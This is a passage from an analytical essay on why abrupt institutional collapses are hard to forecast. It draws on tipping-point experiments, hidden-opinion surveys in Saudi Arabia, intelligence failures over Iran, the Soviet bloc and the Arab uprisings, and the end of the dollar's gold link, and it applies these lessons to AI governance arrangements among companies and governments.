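The gradualists' evidence also has a selection problem. Scholars can follow the slow development of pension systems and apprenticeships because these have lasted for generations, but their studies leave out institutions that collapsed after five years. Geddes showed how studying only revolutions distorts a theory of revolution, and studying only survivors could similarly make gradual change look more common than it is. The budget figures also contradict Streeck and Thelen less than both sides imply, since most of the budget changes were tiny. The two sides disagree about how much of the total transformation comes from the many small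 changes and how much from the few large ones, and the answer may differ between a pension system and a safety pledge.

Slow change can also prevent sudden change or prepare the way for it. When legislators add to a rule or amend it as circumstances change, they may relieve pressure that would otherwise have broken it. Drift can instead make sudden failure more likely, because each year the unchanged text fits the world a little less, and people who would once have defended it have less to defend. Exhaustion is hard to distinguish from Greif and Laitin's self-undermining institution, except that Greif and Laitin expect a point at which compliance stops. A forecaster who follows Streeck and Thelen can often foresee the direction of change and something of its pace, but will learn little about triggers, because Streeck and Thelen often describe change that has none. They also provide no way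 to tell which slowly weakening arrangement will fail suddenly.

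## Experiments on sudden changes of social norms

In experiments with small groups of paid volunteers, researchers decide what each volunteer gains by conforming and can run the same society several times, whereas nobody can rerun the Iranian revolution with one citizen's threshold changed. Such experiments can therefore test whether a tiny difference decides if an arrangement holds, and whether someone who knows everybody's incentives can predict which arrangements will break down.

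### How many dissenters it takes

Earlier estimates of the share of committed dissenters needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10 percent, in computer simulations of language, to 30 or 40 percent, in studies of women's place in organizations and politics. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both members typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know the size of their group and saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on a single name.

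The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the total, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of 6 percent of the ordinary members in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and each time they won over at least 72 percent of the others. In one pair of groups, the attempt that succeeded had just one more confederate than the attempt that failed.

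The model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data can explain why ordinary members switched while most of their partners still used the old name. In the model, people remember roughly their last twelve partners and use whichever name was more common among them. Partners come at random, so occasionally someone meets enough dissenters in a short time to switch. In a rough calculation for a large group, with ties decided by coin toss, if dissenters are 21 percent of the group, about 1.5 percent of the others switch at first. These converts make everyone else slightly more likely to switch, but the converted share levels off at about 2 percent. If dissenters are 25 percent, about 3.4 percent of the others switch at first, and the number of converts keeps growing until nearly everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues' own simulations put the tipping point for large groups at 24.3 percent.

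An observer watching only the ordinary members in the early rounds would therefore have had to distinguish 1.5 percent from 3.4 percent. Counting the committed dissenters would have been far more informative.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point rises with the length of people's memories but stays well below half. Their participants also had no reason to care which name won, and the confederates lost nothing by dissenting. People who want to change a real arrangement usually have to be persuaded to go first and accept some personal loss.

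### Predicting which groups will change

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020; journal version 2021) built that cost into the experiment in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students into 54 separate societies, most with 20 members. In every round, each member met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. In each later round, every member who still preferred blue had a 10 percent chance of switching permanently to preferring green. All members knew this rate, so they could work out that a majority would probably prefer green by round 8 and about 90 percent by round 23.

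According to Andreoni and colleagues' 2017 draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap*, members earned 30 points for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for choosing the other. If two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every person in the society whose choice differed from their own. Someone who preferred green and was the first to choose it would lose 4 × 19 = 76 points and end the round with −46, instead of the 20 they would get by sticking with blue.

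These numbers give the society's tipping threshold. If a share q of the other members choose green, then someone who prefers green can expect:

- From choosing green: 30 − 76(1 − q)²
- From choosing blue: 20 − 76q²

The two are equal when q is 0.43. Above 43 percent, even someone who thinks their own choice will influence nobody does better by joining the change. In general, the threshold is 1/2 − b/(2P), where b is the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour and P is the largest possible penalty.

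A society gets that far only if some people accept temporary losses in the hope of bringing the change forward. If someone thinks that defecting now will bring it forward by γ rounds, their personal threshold is 1/2 − (1 + γ)b/(2P). With the payoffs above, a person will defect first only if they think this will bring the change forward by at least 6.6 rounds. If the reward for green rises from 30 points to 50, about 1.5 rounds is enough. Simulations with plausible values of γ suggested that societies with a tipping threshold below 35 percent would almost always abandon blue, and that the chance of change would fall quickly towards zero above that.

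The researchers ran six societies under each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalties | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
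| Prize for those who led the way | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly classified 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. Half of those societies changed, so guessing from the base rate would have got about 12 right. The model also correctly classified all ten of Centola's groups. This is strong evidence that threshold models can work. It is less impressive as a forecast, because Andreoni and colleagues estimated the spread of γ partly from the behaviour they were explaining. However, a version fitted to only some of the conditions did about as well on the rest. For the fourth row, they also needed to see which penalties the members chose.

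The threshold was 43 percent in all of the last five rows, so a forecaster who looked only at the threshold would have predicted no change in any of their 30 societies, but 16 changed. (*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary for VoxEU, reports ten changes in the poll and public information conditions combined, while the working paper reports nine.) Across all 54 societies, this forecaster would have been right 37 times, or 69 percent. Andreoni and colleagues expected the poll and the public information to help most, because both let members coordinate their expectations. But they could only measure how much expectations had moved by looking at what people then did.

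The poll is the most surprising case. Members voted on which colour they would like everyone to choose. About three quarters of them should have preferred green by then, but only 51 percent voted for it, according to slides that Andreoni and colleagues presented in 2018. Five of the six societies still went on to change. Members already knew roughly how preferences had shifted, so the poll mainly gave them a public signal to act on together, much as an announcement does in the currency attack models.

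In the baseline societies, no more than 20 percent of members ever chose green at one time. One participant recalled, "I didn't want to be the person who starts the change". When members could set the penalties for one another, they set them too high and raised them over time, even though nearly all would have gained from switching. They seem to have wanted to avoid the losses of the transition, and those who had just suffered a large loss were especially likely to punish others. Immediate feedback also discouraged the first people to choose green by showing them that most people were still choosing blue.

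### Measuring hidden opinion

Andreoni's participants knew how fast preferences were changing. People outside a laboratory usually have to guess, and they will guess badly if others hide their views, as in Kuran's model. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not share it.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) compared men's own views on women working with their guesses about other men's views in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed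 to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. The effect came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. Nine percent of the first group were employed outside the home, compared with 7 percent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

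Correcting the mistake changed behaviour but didn't set off a cascade. About two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. The hidden majority already existed in 2010–2011, when 77 percent of Saudi men in a national survey supported married women's right to work outside the home. Finding it then would not have shown when behaviour would change.

A survey can find hidden opinion only if people answer honestly. In the Riyadh sessions, the men answered on their phones, seated so that neighbours could not see their screens. The local surveyors had the men's names but never saw their answers, and the researchers received the answers with only the last three digits of each phone number.

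Some people may not trust even these precautions. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their view on the sensitive subject. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, then about 80 percent of people agree with the sensitive one. The method assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the others. It also reveals the views of anyone who agrees with every statement or with none.

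Bursztyn and colleagues compared the list method with a direct anonymous question in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Support for women working was 80 percent by the list method and 82 percent by the direct question, so the men had apparently been hiding their views from one another but not from the researchers. In a later survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while those who discussed it very often were off by only 4.

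At least one later study, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, checked the result by surveying male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The students also underestimated support for women working, but questions about the effect on the family produced a markedly different pattern. Opinion on a broad principle may therefore be a poor guide to opinion on its consequences. Similarly, officials who privately favour "stronger oversight of AI" in a survey might not defend a particular licensing rule.

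List experiments also need a lot of people. If individual totals typically vary by about 0.9 statements, two groups of 730 give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 50 senior officials split into two groups of 25, the margin would be about 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. An ordinary anonymous survey would be more precise, but a handful of senior officials who know one another may doubt that their answers are really anonymous.

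### From the laboratory to institutions

On 3 September 1967, all drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right. In *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, Efferson (2021) uses this case to show how unusual such a clean switch is. Drivers all want to be on the same side as everyone else, they don't much care which side it is, and this doesn't change over time. Efferson argues that where groups build their identities around opposite behaviours, there may be no tipping point, and winning over one group can harden the other's opposition. If support for an AI rule split along party lines, a rising number of supporters might not mean that opponents were about to give way.

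Most AI governance arrangements also involve far fewer actors than these experiments. In Andreoni and colleagues' simulations, chance had little effect on the outcome once a society had at least ten members. If six AI companies all let outside experts test their models before release, two departures take the share of defectors from zero to 33 percent, so there may be no gradual build-up to observe. Centola and colleagues' theory assumes that everybody has the same power and resources, but the departure of the market leader could matter more than that of three other companies, and a government that controls access to a large market could matter more than all six.

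Companies and governments can also do things that the participants could not. They can negotiate in private and leave an arrangement together, so that none of them suffers for leaving first and outsiders get no warning. Or they can sign contracts that punish whoever leaves. The researchers fixed the penalties in most of the experiments, but governments can change theirs when an arrangement comes under pressure.

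The largest obstacle is that outsiders cannot see the payoffs. In Andreoni and colleagues' formula, a tipping threshold of 35 percent means that the benefit of changing is 30 percent of the largest possible penalty. The researchers knew that this ratio was 13 percent in their baseline societies and 39 percent in those with the higher reward, so both forecasts were easy. A company considering dropping its safety tests would compare the revenue from an earlier release with possible fines, lost customers and staff resignations. An outside analyst might put the gain anywhere between 15 and 40 percent of the worst loss, and the model gives opposite forecasts at the ends of that range.

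## Political regimes whose collapse surprised the experts

The researchers who ran those experiments set the payoffs themselves, but intelligence analysts and academics who study foreign governments have to estimate them from outside. When they get a country badly wrong, someone usually investigates, as happened after the fall of the Shah of Iran, the end of communism in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and the Arab uprisings of 2011.

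### Iran, 1978–79

In the preface to an August 1978 paper, the CIA wrote that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi fled five months later, and the monarchy fell in February 1979. In the CIA's post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) traced the sentence to a study of who might succeed the Shah. The study was finished in early summer and was not meant to assess that year's protests. Apparently nobody asked whether it was still fit to publish in late August.

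Two years before the Shah left Iran, the State Department's intelligence bureau expected "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s" (Byrne, *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, 2019). About a hundred days before he left, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected him to stay in power for another ten years, according to the University of North Carolina magazine *Endeavors* (2008).

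These forecasts rested on little information. The CIA had two analysts working on Iran's politics and two on its economy, according to Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of a later book by Jervis. American officials had few contacts with the opposition, partly because the Shah resented such contacts, and the opponents they did meet were mostly Westernized. Devlin and Jervis found that nobody had asked a rank-and-file protester what his grievances were or which leaders he respected. Because Iranian politics looked stable, collecting information about it was a low priority, and without that information analysts had little reason to doubt its stability.

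The analysts believed that the Shah would use force if things became serious and that the opposition would split. Almost no evidence could contradict either belief until it was too late. If the Shah held back, analysts could conclude that things were not yet serious. The two beliefs also conflicted, since repression would probably have united the opposition, and repression became harder the longer the Shah waited for a split. A policy analyst who is sure that a government will enforce a neglected AI rule "if it ever really matters" holds the same kind of belief.

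The analysts were also reluctant to issue a new warning because earlier ones had proved wrong. In US intelligence estimates of the late 1950s and early 1960s, analysts had concluded that the Shah probably could not survive. He survived, putting down serious unrest in 1963 with brutal force, and by 1978 he had enjoyed fifteen years of unbroken success.

Some officials dissented. Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk, was probably the most pessimistic official in Washington. In October 1978 the diplomat John Stempel reported that ordinary Iranians were seriously discussing alternatives to the monarchy for the first time in twenty years. A State Department draft from late September came closest to a proper forecast, but officials shelved it. The draft described the Shah as out of immediate danger but called it doubtful that he would last another 18 to 24 months.

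Devlin and Jervis concluded that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in what they had thought of the Shah long before the protests. People who had always considered him a weak, bad ruler took the unrest seriously, but Devlin and Jervis suspected that many of them had wrongly expected him to fall before. They also didn't assume that the pessimists had understood Iran better all along, because the oil boom of the 1970s might have created the weakness after the pessimists had made up their minds.

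No single event brought the Shah of Iran down. He had relaxed political controls in 1977, then tightened them that November. Protests grew through 1978, with lulls that looked like recoveries. In the autumn strikes spread to the oilfields, and on 6 November the Shah appointed a military government, but he never used all the force he had. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who falls into a coma in autumn 1977 and wakes up the following summer, amazed at how strong the opposition has become. Analysts who followed events throughout compared each demonstration with the previous month's and saw nothing startling. A base rate would not have helped them much either, because Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had overthrown an entrenched regime that still had large, united security forces behind it.

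Devlin and Jervis mainly recommended that analysts write down precise predictions, so that they notice when events contradict them. In August 1978, for example, the US embassy suggested that a new prime minister and a serious campaign against corruption might satisfy moderate opponents. Within weeks the Shah had conceded more than that without satisfying them, but nobody went back to the prediction. Observers had also been expecting a crackdown since December 1977. If they had specified how much disorder would provoke it, they would have learned months earlier that something was wrong with their picture of the Shah. Devlin and Jervis thought that analysts who started from the usual beliefs could hardly have recognized the danger much before September, so better methods might have gained them only a month or two.

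Other inquiries put more of the blame on policymakers. Byrne describes detailed embassy reports on the religious opposition that may never have reached senior officials, partly because diplomats sent them as low-priority airgrams. *Policy Perception and Misperception* treats Iran as a failure of policy more than of intelligence. *The View from Somewhere* faults analysts for leaving out Washington's influence on the Shah. The omission was serious because the United States was urging him to use as little force as possible, which bore directly on whether he would crack down.

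#### Did the revolutionaries know?

In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2004) doubts that any analysis would have been enough to predict the Iranian Revolution, because Iranians themselves did not know what they were going to do. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the Shah, visited Khomeini near Paris on 22 October 1978 and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free elections the following summer. Khomeini astonished him by replying that the revolution would soon succeed completely. Less than four months later, Bazargan was prime minister. Khomeini's delegates in Tehran were so unsure of winning that they kept no minutes until after the revolution had succeeded.

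Kurzman also interviewed more than a hundred Iranians, whom he approached in Istanbul after Iran refused him a visa. One had gone to a demonstration only to watch, but joined in after seeing the size of the crowd. This fits Kuran's model, but Kurzman rejects the idea that the revolution simply released opposition that people had been hiding. He argues that people's wishes changed as their sense of what was possible changed. If he is right, a 1977 survey would have missed much of the opposition of 1978 even if everyone had answered honestly, because that opposition did not exist yet.

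His evidence on this point is mixed. In September 1978 Bazargan did not believe that religious scholars could run a government, but a month later he sided with Khomeini. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been betting on the likely winner. A banker told an interviewer that he supported Khomeini "for now", as the best hope of getting rid of the people in charge, which sounds more like a bet.

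Kurzman goes further and questions whether anyone can explain the revolution. He argues that explaining an event means claiming that somebody who knew its causes beforehand would have expected it. If some cause was powerful enough to topple the Shah, the Iranians who lived with it should have expected his fall, yet they were very unsure what would happen. One answer is that they could not see everything that mattered. Almost nobody knew that the Shah had cancer, and nobody in the street could know how reluctant he was to order troops to shoot. The Iranians' confusion is good evidence that no one could have predicted the month the regime would fall, but weaker evidence that outsiders could not have recognized how fragile it was.

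### Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, 1989–91

In 1987 almost every Western specialist expected communist rule to survive Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, as Lipset and Bence (1994) found in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*. Archie Brown, a British optimist, hoped for contested elections and more use of markets within the existing institutions. William Odom, a senior US Army analyst, reasoned that Gorbachev must want only limited change, because he would have almost no chance of controlling a fundamental one. Odom was probably right about both the danger and the intention, but he overlooked the possibility that limited reforms might start a change Gorbachev could not control.

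Specialists had plenty of evidence of Soviet problems. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. But most scholars, and the CIA, relied on official statistics that seemed to put Soviet output at about 60 percent of America's. The problems were also long-standing. Walder (1994) points out that what looks in retrospect like a relentlessly mounting crisis had shortly before seemed to show that these regimes could withstand such problems.

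The two main academic schools of thought on the Soviet Union made its collapse hard to imagine, for opposite reasons. One saw a totalitarian state that controlled society too thoroughly for fundamental change to begin. The other, which dominated from the 1970s, saw a system in which interest groups bargained and which was flexible enough to adapt. Jerry Hough, the most aggressive advocate of this second view, thought the existing framework would very probably survive in some form however the system evolved.

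Was the collapse foreseen all the same? The political scientist Adam Przeworski called 1989 "a dismal failure of political science", but Lipset and Bence found several people who had expected something like it:

| Forecaster | How the end would come | When |
|---|---|---|
| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident, 1970 | Popular anger once living standards stopped rising; revolt by national minorities | 1980s |
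| Bernard Levin, journalist, 1977 | Officials who had secretly lost faith would reach the top and change the system peacefully | 14 July 1989, "for neatness' sake" |
| Daniel Patrick Moynihan, US senator, 1979–80 | Economic decline, rising mortality, ethnic tension | Possibly the 1980s |
| Randall Collins, sociologist, 1980 | An overstretched state would lose central control, then its outlying republics | Extensive decline very likely before 2000 |
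| Richard Pipes, historian, 1984 | Deadlock between rulers and ruled, ending in reform or revolution | No date |
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, political scientist, 1989 | Break-up was one of five possible outcomes, but prolonged turmoil was likelier | No date for break-up |

The communist governments of Eastern Europe gave up power in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The decade Amalrik predicted was right for Eastern Europe and slightly early for the Soviet Union. He was also right about the national minorities, but he wrongly expected mass violence and a long war with China that would bring down the regime. Levin came closest to predicting how the collapse would happen, since the decisive changes began at the top of the party and were mostly peaceful. His date was strikingly close, but it was the two hundredth anniversary of the storming of the Bastille, and he had just written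 that guessing the date was neither possible nor useful. Collins got much of the mechanism right and gave a deadline, although his window of twenty years was wide. Moynihan listed real weaknesses but did not explain how they would bring the state down.

None of these forecasters foresaw the whole collapse, though the best forecasts identified the Soviet Union's fragility. Even this record makes forecasters look better than they were, because Lipset and Bence were looking for people who had turned out to be right. Many people wrote about the Soviet Union's future over seventy years, and some would have guessed the right decade by luck.

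Moscow triggered the collapse of the East European governments. According to *Legitimation from the Top to Civil Society*, they had justified their rule by an official theory of history that the Soviet Union upheld, and they lost confidence in their right to rule once Moscow stopped upholding it. In August 1991 communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, banned the Communist Party. Ordinary people were as surprised as the scholars. Four months after communism fell in East Germany, a polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. According to the New York Review of Books, 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it was a total surprise. Even the 5 percent is probably too high because of hindsight bias.

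Lipset and Bence judge the specialists using the sociologist Daniel Bell's distinction between slow social change and the decisions of rulers. Scholars can chart social change fairly well, but rulers' decisions depend on accident and personality. For example, the historian Moshe Lewin showed in 1988 that an educated, urban society had outgrown the Soviet state, yet he predicted the political outcome no better than his colleagues. Lipset and Bence therefore blame scholars for describing the Soviet Union in a way that ruled out collapse, not for failing to predict what Gorbachev and Yeltsin would do.

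They think ideology is one reason. Most specialists leaned to the left and were reluctant to believe that central planning could not work, while Levin came from the right and Moynihan from a strongly anti-Stalinist part of the left. This can't be the whole explanation, because much of the right also thought the Soviet system too strong to collapse from within. Jeane Kirkpatrick, who became influential under President Reagan, saw no historical grounds for expecting such regimes to transform themselves.

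Their other explanation is more convincing. Academics took the Soviet Union's long existence for granted and asked what held it together, while its critics outside the universities looked for what might break it. A book of essays that Brzezinski edited in 1969 offers a small test. Six of its fourteen contributors thought collapse was a serious possibility, though not soon. They were four of the six non-academics and two of the eight academics. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the non-academics' favour about one time in six, so the book supports the explanation only weakly.

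### The Arab uprisings of 2011

In 2005 the political scientist Gregory Gause argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should not encourage democracy in the Arab world, because its authoritarian allies there were stable. Six years later he called this judgment "spectacularly wrong", in an article that Middle East Forum reprinted as *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*. Many others made the same mistake. According to Gardner (2011), in *The Psychology and Unpredictability of Revolution*, Israel's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee on the day the unrest in Egypt began that President Hosni Mubarak's government was in no danger, but Mubarak resigned less than three weeks later.

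Unlike the CIA in Iran, these scholars knew that the governments were deeply unpopular. They also knew that Arabs voted in large numbers when they had a real choice, and that people had rebelled before. The puzzle seemed to be why the rulers had nevertheless survived for forty years while dictatorships fell in Latin America, Eastern Europe and elsewhere. Middle East Forum's *The Suddenly New Study of Egypt* describes how the study of Mubarak's Egypt became "a study of stasis".

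Some scholars think Gause was too hard on his field. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab Uprisings* points to a large body of work on protest and everyday resistance, such as Asef Bayat's on street politics, which nearly every graduate student would have read. *Unrest in the Arab World* also finds the field's record better than its critics allow, though it grants that nobody predicted the uprisings or the form they took. This defence shows that scholars had studied the forces involved, but not that anyone had given those forces a realistic chance of winning.

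Within about a month of Mohamed Bouazizi's self-immolation in Tunisia, uprisings had spread across the region. Gause thinks specialists failed to foresee this spread because they assumed Arabs' sense of a shared political identity had faded. Arab activists had closely followed Iran's mass protests in 2009, but no Arab crowds copied them. But when Tunisians and then Egyptians brought down their presidents, people in other Arab countries concluded they could do the same.

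Contagion of this kind undermines forecasts made one country at a time. Suppose each of ten governments has a 2 percent chance of falling in a given year. If those chances are independent, three or more will fall in the same year only about once in 1,200 years. In 2011 the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya all fell. A forecaster could have estimated each country's average risk about right and still badly underestimated the chance of such a year.

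Gause mainly criticizes specialists for trusting too much in armies and state-run economies. They assumed that Arab armies would never desert the rulers, many of whom had been officers. Researchers had studied the military closely when coups were common in the 1950s and 1960s, then lost interest when the coups stopped. In 2011, the armies of Egypt and Tunisia, which were fairly professional and drawn from a mostly homogeneous population, sided with the protesters. In Libya and Yemen, units led by the rulers' relatives fought on while others defected or went home. In Bahrain, the Sunni-led security forces stood by the Sunni monarchy that ruled a Shiite majority, because their commanders would probably have lost their jobs if it fell.

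Gause derived this pattern from past events, but he named Syria as a test. He wrote that President Bashar al-Assad would probably keep power if officers from his Alawite minority remained loyal. Assad held on for more than thirteen years, then fell in December 2024 to a rebel offensive that took less than two weeks. The pattern explains much of his long survival but offered no way to predict when he would fall.

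The economic argument was right about most governments with oil money, which used it to buy support. Of the seven major Arab oil exporters, only Libya faced a serious challenge. Governments without much oil had been selling state companies and cutting subsidies, and some scholars expected the people who gained from these reforms to defend the governments that made them. But in Egypt and Tunisia the sales enriched the presidents' relatives and enraged nearly everyone else. Few of the people who gained defended the government, and some led the revolt, including Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who was likely to do well under Mubarak. Still, attributing the collapses to economic reform would repeat Skocpol's mistake about military defeat, because Jordan and Morocco had made similar reforms and their monarchies survived.

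### Recurring mistakes and the regimes that survived

Specialists relied heavily on elite or official sources in Iran and the Soviet Union, but less so in the Arab countries, where they knew that the public was angry. Talking to more people would have helped the CIA see that the Shah was fragile. It would not have shown when he would fall, since the Iranians and East Germans who took part in their countries' revolutions were surprised too.

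In all three cases specialists treated long survival as proof of strength, when it is only some evidence of it. By a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a regime that has lasted n years has a 1 in (n + 2) chance of falling in the next year, if one knows nothing else about it. That gives about 6 percent for the Shah in 1978, counting from 1963, and a little over 1 percent for the Soviet Union in 1989. These are sensible starting points, but they assume that conditions have not changed. The Shah survived in 1963 because he was willing to have protesters shot, so his record was reassuring only if he was still willing to do that.

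There is some evidence that dissent carried professional risks. In November 1978 the US ambassador in Tehran, William Sullivan, warned Washington that it was time to think the unthinkable about the Shah, and President Carter wanted to sack him, according to Times Higher Education's *The improbable revolt*. Collins had trouble getting his 1980 article into academic journals, and it appeared in his own book in 1986. Still, Byrne notes that Sullivan's message is credited with significantly influencing policy, and Devlin and Jervis found no sign that CIA analysts had distorted their judgments to please anyone. Everyday incentives may have mattered more. The agency rewarded short items on the latest events, and an analyst gained nothing by spending a month on an unlikely alternative.

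People who warned of a collapse seldom said when it would happen. In 1969 the historian Robert Conquest wrote that the Soviet political system was dangerously unsuited to its society and that the resulting change might be sudden and catastrophic, but he gave no date. The State Department's doubts about whether the Shah would stay in power over the next 18 to 24 months were much more useful because they covered a specific period.

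These habits also led to many correct forecasts. Somebody who assumed in 2005 that the monarchies of Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia would last because they always had was right about all three in 2011. Devlin and Jervis thought that the dominant view is usually correct, or at least closer to the truth than most of the alternatives. Any assessment of these habits therefore has to include the regimes that survived, as Geddes included countries without revolutions when she studied revolutions.

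Predictions of collapse have also failed. Anyone who had predicted every year from 1958 that the Shah would fall within twelve months would have been wrong about twenty times before being right. After he fell, many US officials expected the new Islamic government to collapse soon too, but it outlasted nearly all their careers. In June 2009 vast crowds filled Iran's streets. Kurzman wrote that week that security forces were standing back "just like in 1978", but the government survived. The arguments against central planning applied to China and Vietnam as well as to the Soviet Union, but the Chinese and Vietnamese communist parties kept power while turning to markets. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang wrongly predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five years, or perhaps ten.

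Devlin and Jervis noticed in 1979 that the CIA's rare post-mortems dealt with events it had failed to predict. The agency did not investigate cases where it had expected a government to fall and the government survived, so nobody could say whether its analysts generally overestimated or underestimated how stable governments were.

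## Financial and arms control arrangements that ended abruptly

Monetary agreements, bank supervision and arms treaties bind a small number of governments or companies, which publish accounts, sign documents and employ people to watch one another. In this respect they resemble AI governance more than revolutions do. Their weaknesses ought also to be easier to see, since anyone could look up how much gold the United States held, whereas nobody could count the Iranians who were ready to march in 1978. Three such arrangements that ended abruptly are the dollar's link to gold (1971), the US securities regulator's supervision of Wall Street's investment banks (2008) and a US–Russian missile treaty (2019).

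### The dollar's link to gold

At Bretton Woods in 1944, the Allied governments agreed on a system of fixed exchange rates. Other countries fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised foreign central banks to exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. To defend their exchange rates, central banks held reserves of gold and dollars. The dollars earned interest and were supposedly as safe as gold.

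Gold production could not keep up with the growth of world trade, so most new reserves had to be dollars. Foreigners could accumulate dollars only if the United States kept paying out more abroad than it took in. Robert Triffin, an economist at Yale, told Congress in 1959, and argued in a book the next year, that this could not last. If the United States ended its deficits, the world would run short of reserves, but if it continued them, foreigners would eventually hold far more dollars than it could redeem for gold, and they would lose confidence in its promise to do so. Economists call this the Triffin dilemma.

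Two decades later Triffin (1978), in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis*, reviewed how the forecast had turned out. By his rough estimates, foreign central banks' dollar reserves rose from $10 billion at the end of 1959 to $20 billion at the end of 1969. Over the same decade the US gold stock fell from about $19.5 billion to $11.9 billion at the official price. Foreign central banks held about 50 cents for each dollar of US gold in 1959 and $1.70 in 1969. Foreign claims on the US government and US banks, including those of private holders, came to $49 billion in 1969, four times the value of the gold stock. Private holders had no right to exchange their dollars for US gold, but they could sell them to a central bank that had that right.

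If dollars and gold had each changed at a steady rate over the decade, central banks' dollar holdings would have exceeded the US gold stock in about 1965. The link between the dollar and gold lasted another six years. Someone with perfect data who expected the system to fail once the United States could no longer fully keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold would therefore have predicted its end about six years too early.

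Triffin was wrong too. In November 1960 he wrote of "the imminent threat to the once mighty U.S. dollar", in a passage quoted by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which the Bretton Woods conference created to oversee the system. His publishers had worried that the crisis would be over before they could print the book. In 1978 he admitted that he had been "totally wrong" about how many dollars foreign central banks would absorb and for how long.

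He gave several reasons for their patience. Some central banks bought dollars out of habit, and some feared repeating the 1930s, when a flight from the British pound had brought down an earlier version of the system. The United States also applied pressure, for instance by threatening to withdraw its troops from Germany. The most interesting reason is that the central banks faced a coordination problem. If a country stopped buying dollars, its currency would rise and its exports would become more expensive. France might have accepted that if German and Italian exports had also become more expensive, but it would not let Renault lose customers to Volkswagen and Fiat. The point at which each country would stop buying dollars therefore depended on what its neighbours did, and nobody could work it out from the gold figures.

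Officials first dismissed the problem, then acted on it. In 1959 the US Treasury secretary and the head of the IMF told Congress that the Fund could cope "under any foreseeable conditions". A year later President-elect Kennedy brought up Triffin's ideas with Robert Roosa, who was about to run international monetary policy at the Treasury. Roosa and his colleagues then worked to slow the conversion of dollars into gold. They sold foreign governments bonds that protected them against a devaluation of the dollar, arranged currency swaps between central banks, and joined other countries in selling gold in London to keep the market price near $35 an ounce. When that became too expensive in 1968, the central banks let the private price float and traded gold at $35 only with one another.

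None of this removed the dilemma. Triffin wanted countries to keep at least 20 percent of their reserves as deposits at the IMF. The IMF would then create new reserves at a controlled rate, so that the world no longer depended on American deficits. Governments agreed to create a new reserve asset at the IMF, the Special Drawing Right, but they added it to gold and dollars instead of replacing them. By 1978 it made up 3 percent of reserves.

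By January 1968 the system's weakness was common knowledge in Washington. Congressman Charles Goodell (1968), in *Republican Balance-of-Payments Seminar*, asked whether the system had become so fragile that it might collapse without warning. Almost $1 billion in gold had left the country the previous month. Triffin told the same seminar that the system was dead or dying, but he was "very much puzzled as to what the ultimate outcome will be". He thought the dollar might be reduced to the currency of a regional bloc, as the pound had been, if governments did nothing.

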